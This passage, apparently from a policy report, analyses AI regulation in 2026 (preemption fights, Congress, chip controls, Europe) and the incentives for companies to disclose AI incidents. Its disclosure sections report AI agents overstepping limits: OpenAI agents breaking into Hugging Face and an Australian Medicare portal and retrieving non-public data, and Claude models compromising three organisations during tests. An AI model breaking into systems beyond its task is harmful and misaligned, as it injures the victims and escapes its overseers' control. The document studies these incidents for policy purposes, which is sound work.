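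Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz were leading funders of Leading the Future, a political group that wants national rules to replace state ones. In November 2025 the group chose its first target, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports regulation in February 2026. A year after the campaign against Bores began, Brockman called for limits on superintelligence in the essay he co-wrote.

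OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* argues that AI at about present levels of capability should face few extra rules and no "50-state patchwork", and treats superintelligence separately. This distinction partly explains the difference between OpenAI's requests and its lobbying. It is coherent, but it lets a company support strict rules for a future system while opposing the rules on its current products.

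Other states, including Illinois (SB 315) and Utah (HB 286), took up frontier AI bills in 2026. By contrast, the original version of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, let state-approved private bodies certify models and gave certified developers a defence against lawsuits. That defence conflicts with Amodei's argument in his latest essay that obeying safety rules should not protect a company from liability if it fails to take reasonable care.

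Developers' warnings probably helped get these state bills considered, since sponsors could cite the companies' own statements about catastrophe. But the companies' objections and the governors' wish to keep the industry in their states influenced the content of the final laws more, and both laws that passed require less than SB 1047 would have.

### Why Trump rejected a slowdown

President Trump responded to Amodei's September essay within days. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He mainly argued that the United States led China and should not give up that lead. He also called the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call with Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference. Huang heads Nvidia, which might sell fewer chips if the AI industry slowed down.

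Trump asked when any industry's leaders had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them if strongly applied. Aircraft makers asked for regulation in the 1920s, but they expected it to bring them customers. Amodei's plan would not obviously bankrupt Anthropic either, so Trump's question gives more reason to doubt that the rules would be severe than to doubt that the danger is real.

David Sacks argued that a company frightened by its own unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission. He added that companies had a selfish reason to do so, because they could face huge lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. A company can slow down alone, but it can't make its competitors follow. Ya Libnan reports that Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture after the November essay, this time on behalf of companies that make small custom models.

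Amodei argues that the United States has enough of a lead over China to take reasonable precautions and can slow China down by restricting its access to chips. If he is right, a modest delay is compatible with the president's aim. Much depends on the size of the lead, because a 90-day wait would use up a small part of a two-year lead but most of a four-month lead.

### Efforts to override state laws

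The administration also tried to stop states from regulating. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state laws. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

Trump then used his executive powers. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed to declare that federal regulation overrides some state rules, such as those in Colorado's AI law, where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's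 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws.

Political pressure stopped or weakened state AI legislation faster than the courts did. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent but failed in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary by more than two to one, and he plans to reintroduce the bill. In May, Colorado replaced its law with a weaker one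 before any court had ruled on the original.

In June, House members circulated a draft federal bill that would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose it.

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, is narrower. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and would stop states from adding requirements on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing that clause so that states could keep stricter laws and the federal law would override only weaker ones. She also wants to require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

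Amodei supports a federal minimum of this kind and publicly opposed the 2025 moratorium. The technology industry's trade association, CCIA, would rather have one national standard. Its head, Matt Schruers, told a panel that companies already face contradictory state rules (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Some internet safety laws require them to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do so. CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 is much less persuasive. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's assumption that businesses would adopt AI faster.

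### The new Congress and the veto

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The new members take office in January.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a tactic a minority can use to prevent a vote. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house.

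| Threshold | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thinks an AI safety bill could get 60 votes in the Senate but not yet the 67 needed to override a veto. Several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley, have already pushed for action. An override would require about a quarter of Senate Republicans and nearly a fifth of House Republicans to defy a president of their own party.

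Voters gave Congress a reason to act, but it is unclear what they wanted. In an NBC exit poll, more than half said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Because the question combined the two issues, it did not separate voters angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills from those who fear losing control of superintelligence. Wiblin ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the result. He also cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, wanted to keep AI safety rules even if development slowed.

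In his view, the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic researcher's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. Amodei's September warning also relied on the break-in, so their effects are hard to separate. The order of events suggests that warnings alone were not enough. Developers had warned Congress since 2023, but support grew quickly only after the summer of 2026, when lawmakers could cite the break-in and faced an election. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI safety caucus in November.

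As of early December, Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act or the Casar–Sanders ban, or written any of Amodei's five principles into law. The main federal result of the autumn's warnings was the voluntary White House accord.

Democrats can still investigate without the president's signature. Wiblin suggests asking company staff under oath which models they are training and whether they have left embarrassing safety tests unpublished. Congress could also fund CAISI, the government's testing body, through a spending bill that the president would find hard to veto.

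### Chip controls in the defence bill

Congress came closest to acting on a different request, for tighter controls on chip technology. Anthropic and OpenAI supported three bills to impose them, and by 4 December congressional leaders had cleared all three for the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries.
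- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips that companies send abroad.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China after a period of negotiation with allies.

The final text was not yet public, and neither house had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three measures had a good chance of becoming law.

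These controls would bind chipmakers and their customers rather than the companies asking for them. They address the developers' worries about China but would not require any American company to test a model or delay its release.

Rivalry with China explains this success better than the safety warnings do. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. Anthropic already favoured tighter export controls, so its support was not the main change. Lau and colleagues write that both parties supported the effort.

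### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has the strongest binding law on frontier models. Its duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, impose fines and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Amodei's plan would go further by also letting officials block training and internal use, whereas the EU law largely exempts research and development before a company puts a model on the market.

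Developers' warnings played only a small part in the EU's AI Act. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, as a law on product safety and fundamental rights. ChatGPT's sudden popularity led legislators to add stricter duties for general-purpose models in 2023. That May, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he withdrew the remark within days. France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation that autumn, partly to protect their own AI companies. Because the EU was already negotiating a bill and had no president who could veto it, legislators could respond to the new technology by amending the text.

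Britain has relied on voluntary testing. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed such a law. In late November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Hassabis, whose company is based in London, endorsed the idea. Such a broad principle is easy to support, but a pact would also need rules defining control and a way to inspect data centres. Britain also can't bind the largest developers by itself, since most of them are American or Chinese.

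Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but Trump declined to go further. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as quoted in a Common Dreams opinion article. The article argues that the two countries could verify compliance with an agreement on frontier AI, because the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories and training needs huge data centres. Washington has not offered Beijing such an agreement, according to the article.

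The incident channel doesn't require either country to slow down, test a model or tell the other about a danger before something goes wrong. Each government can accept it without trusting the other or giving up any advantage, which is probably why they agreed to it and not to the joint limits Amodei had asked for two weeks earlier.

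## How a government's response affects later warnings

The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on for reporting AI incidents is useful only if the two governments hear about incidents, and they often depend on the company responsible to tell them. A company deciding whether to tell officials will consider how they treated the last one that did. Developers could learn to keep quiet if officials are harsh, but if officials are very lenient, developers could conclude that they can carry on as before as long as they give a warning.

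### When it pays to disclose

Suppose a company discovers a danger in its own product and can either report it or hide it. R is the loss it expects from the official response to a report, such as fines, lost sales and staff time spent on inquiries. S is the value of any help officials give in return. If the company hides the danger, q is the chance that someone exposes it and F is the penalty that follows. A company that cares only about money reports when

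R − S < qF

Suppose a company finds a safety problem, and reporting it would lead to a government response that costs the company $100 million but also bring it benefits worth $20 million. Reporting would then have a net cost of $80 million. If the company hides the problem, it has a 30% chance of being found out and losing $200 million, which is an average cost of $60 million, so it stays silent. If officials were more lenient with companies that report problems, and the response cost $60 million instead, the net cost of reporting would fall to $40 million and the company would report.

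Lighter treatment also weakens the company's reason to prevent the danger. Its average loss from each danger of this kind falls from 60 to 40, so a precaution costing 50 is no longer worth buying. Officials can avoid this side effect by making it more costly to hide a danger.

| Policy | Cost of reporting | Average cost of hiding | Company's choice | Most it would pay to prevent the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
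| Starting point | 80 | 60 | Hides | 60 |
| Lighter treatment (R = 60) | 40 | 60 | Reports | 40 |
| Higher penalty for hiding (F = 300) | 80 | 90 | Reports | 80 |
| Higher chance of exposure (q = 0.44) | 80 | 88 | Reports | 80 |

The model leaves out conscience, although some managers will report a danger because they think they should. It also leaves out reputation, which matters a great deal to a company that presents itself as careful. It treats the company as one person, although any employee who knows about the danger might disclose it independently. A 20% chance that an employee will do so raises the chance of exposure from 0.3 to the 0.44 in the bottom row.

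The predictability of a government's response also matters. A response that costs a company 20 half the time and 180 the other half has the same average cost as one that always costs 100, but a company that could not survive a loss of 180 would fear the unpredictable response much more.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

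The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began receiving the reports instead. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all submit reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it has learned.

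The protection from penalties is limited. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. This does not apply to:

- deliberate violations
- crimes and accidents, which NASA refers to the authorities without removing the names
- cases that show a pilot is unqualified or incompetent
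- anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

NASA has collected more than two million reports and now receives about 100,000 in a typical year. It has used them to send thousands of alerts about hazards such as confusing charts and runway markings. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but many other things also improved, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed. The number of reports doesn't show how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary.

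Denmark provides clearer evidence that protection makes people more willing to report. A 2001 law shielded air traffic controllers who reported their own errors and made it an offence not to report them. According to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Because both changes came at once, the figures don't show which mattered more.

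The American system's anonymity and neutral recipient would be hard to copy for AI. Removing names protects one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but so few companies train frontier models that readers could often guess which one had sent a report. There is also no neutral body to receive the reports. CAISI has the necessary expertise, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the Fable 5 directive.

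### How OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems and an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI handled the two disclosures very differently.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew | 20 July | By 12 August |
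| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 23 September |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. Willison gives OpenAI's account of the following days in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 19 July, OpenAI found that its agents had attacked its own internal systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

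Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counts the ten days from the attack. By OpenAI's account, it knew about the attack for only about one of those days, so most of the delay came from not noticing it. That failure was serious, because CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months earlier.

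OpenAI also had little chance of keeping its role secret, because Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In the model, q was high, so the quick disclosure is weak evidence of what the company would do if it could keep an incident secret.

The Medicare breach is a better test because the victim had noticed nothing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages to describe the events. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions. The agent read program files and retrieved non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records.

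OpenAI discovered this while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack. It waited about four weeks before emailing a public address for security tips, at 2.42 am Canberra time. Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, did not see the email until the following afternoon. The message took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, so the government's arrangements added to the delay.

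Anthropic made its first disclosure at the end of July, days after OpenAI's, reporting that its Claude models had compromised three unnamed organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic may have hidden what it knew for three months or failed to notice the incidents, and only the first would be a failure of disclosure. In October, its head of safeguards told Australian politicians that the company had found no cases involving their government's websites.

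### The inquiries in Washington and Canberra

On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI. He sent Altman 16 questions and demanded answers and documents by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information about the risks of its models.

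Much of Hawley's evidence came from an assessment that OpenAI itself had requested. Researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at the company and published 91 pages on how its agents had worked together. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July. Hawley used their findings to call the company's conduct "reckless", because he believed it had seen the agents misbehaving and let the tests continue. But MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) notes that the researchers had not determined when OpenAI became aware of the behaviour.

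The investigation did not clearly punish openness. Hawley also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details and that the researchers could not question the main model involved, and a company that published less would have faced more of that criticism. Another company might still conclude that it should not invite outside researchers.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not attend an Australian Senate hearing on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026). Five days later they appeared before a joint committee of both houses. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and said that the company had waited because it wanted more facts. He now thought it "better to inform even with partial information", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also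 agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email.

On 10 November the government announced a new AI safety regulator with power to penalise companies that do not report incidents "rapidly". It also accepted a recommendation to consider making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI model from doing harm. OpenAI is unlikely to be punished. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the hack minor.

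According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), the joint committee's final report suggests barring regulators from using information in certain compulsory reports to penalize companies, though regulators could still investigate independently and punish what they found. A pilot who reports to NASA gets more protection, because the FAA waives the penalty even if it can prove the violation by other means.

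The Australian proposals would change every part of the company's calculation except the help it receives. Penalties for late reports would raise F, limits on how the reports can be used would lower R, and evaluators working inside the companies would raise q. The proposed crime could undo some of this, because a company that reported a break-in might give prosecutors a reason to start an investigation. The law would therefore have to specify whether a prompt report counts in the company's favour.

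Reporting deadlines are also limited because they usually start when the company discovers the incident. If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare breach within 72 hours of 12 August, Services Australia would have known by 15 August, nearly four weeks earlier than it did. That would still have been eight weeks after the break-in.

### Protection for employees who warn

Employees can make it much harder for a company to hide a danger, but they may lose their jobs, careers or shares for doing so. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to criticise the company. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign, although he expected to give up about $1.7 million. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it would not take anyone's shares.

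In June 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them did not give their names. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report a crime, while many of the risks that worried them were legal. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
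- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts
- support a culture of open criticism
- not punish employees who go public after other channels have failed.

California adopted part of this in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer outside the safety team who learned of the Medicare breach would probably have had to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, and could have used it only if the breach seemed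 illegal.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more people and more dangers. It would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law, and would let them seek reinstatement and double back pay. Congress has not passed it. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists weak whistleblower protection and the lack of compulsory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules.

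Neither the California law nor Grassley's bill would clearly protect someone who goes straight to the public, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026. Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. Lawmakers appeared to be responding partly to him when they questioned OpenAI that week, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Officials have good reason to prefer private reports when the details could help an attacker, but an employee who objects to the whole industry's pace has no obvious official to report to.

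### Whether harsh responses silence developers

The best evidence that punishment discourages disclosure comes from outside AI. Besides the case of the Danish controllers, it includes *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's study of a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations. Facilities reported more often if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. They also reported more often after a recent inspection or enforcement action, which suggests that companies need to fear discovery as well as expect leniency.

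The AI companies' behaviour in 2026 gives the claim less support. Anthropic disclosed its break-ins in July, after the Pentagon's designation and the Fable 5 directive, and it kept issuing warnings afterwards. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 9 September, US time, the date of Hawley's letter. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

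These disclosures do not prove that harsh treatment has no effect. The measures against Anthropic followed a contract dispute and a warning from Amazon, so they did not directly punish self-reporting. Both companies also knew that the Hugging Face attack had prompted outsiders to look for similar cases. Above all, nobody can count the dangers that companies kept quiet about. Evaluators working inside the companies could begin to measure this by comparing the incidents they see with those the companies report.

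The milder claim that unpredictable responses discourage early reports is more plausible. Oppenheimer's 1949 advice appeared among the allegations against him more than four years later, under a new administration. An AI company likewise can't predict whether a report will lead to technical help, a Senate investigation or an order to shut down its product. But delays can have causes other than fear of punishment. Kwon's innocent explanation of the Medicare case may be true, although he had an obvious interest in giving one.

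### Whether leniency replaces restraint

A company can report a danger and carry on regardless, as Southwest Airlines did in 2007. That March, it told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, using a programme that spared airlines penalties for violations they reported. An FAA supervisor then let it fly those aircraft another 1,451 times before it finished the inspections. Six of them turned out to have cracks. Two FAA inspectors told Congress about this in 2008, and Southwest later agreed to pay $7.5 million.

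One case doesn't show that companies usually behave this way. In a second study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities improved their compliance after reporting their own environmental violations. But those facilities had volunteered to report and may already have been more conscientious than others.

Some critics of the AI companies would rather rely on punishment. Thinkable Review's *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations* argues that the heads of these companies should "risk ruin" if they fail to invest in preventing break-ins. That would give them a strong reason to be careful, but if a company loses the same amount whether it confesses or is caught, it has little reason to confess. In the earlier example, with a penalty of 200 in both cases, reporting would cost the company 180 and hiding would still cost only 60. Officials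 would have to offer help worth more than 140 to make reporting the less costly choice.

No government has a leniency programme for frontier AI developers, so there is no direct evidence yet that leniency makes them less careful. OpenAI told the Australian committee that it had substantially increased the share of its computing power devoted to alignment, to a "low double-digit percentage", but outsiders have not verified this. Hawley accused the company of continuing to test its agents after it noticed them misbehaving. That conduct would resemble Southwest's. A reporting law could address both problems by protecting a company only if it stops the dangerous activity when it reports it, and by requiring someone outside the company to check that it has stopped.
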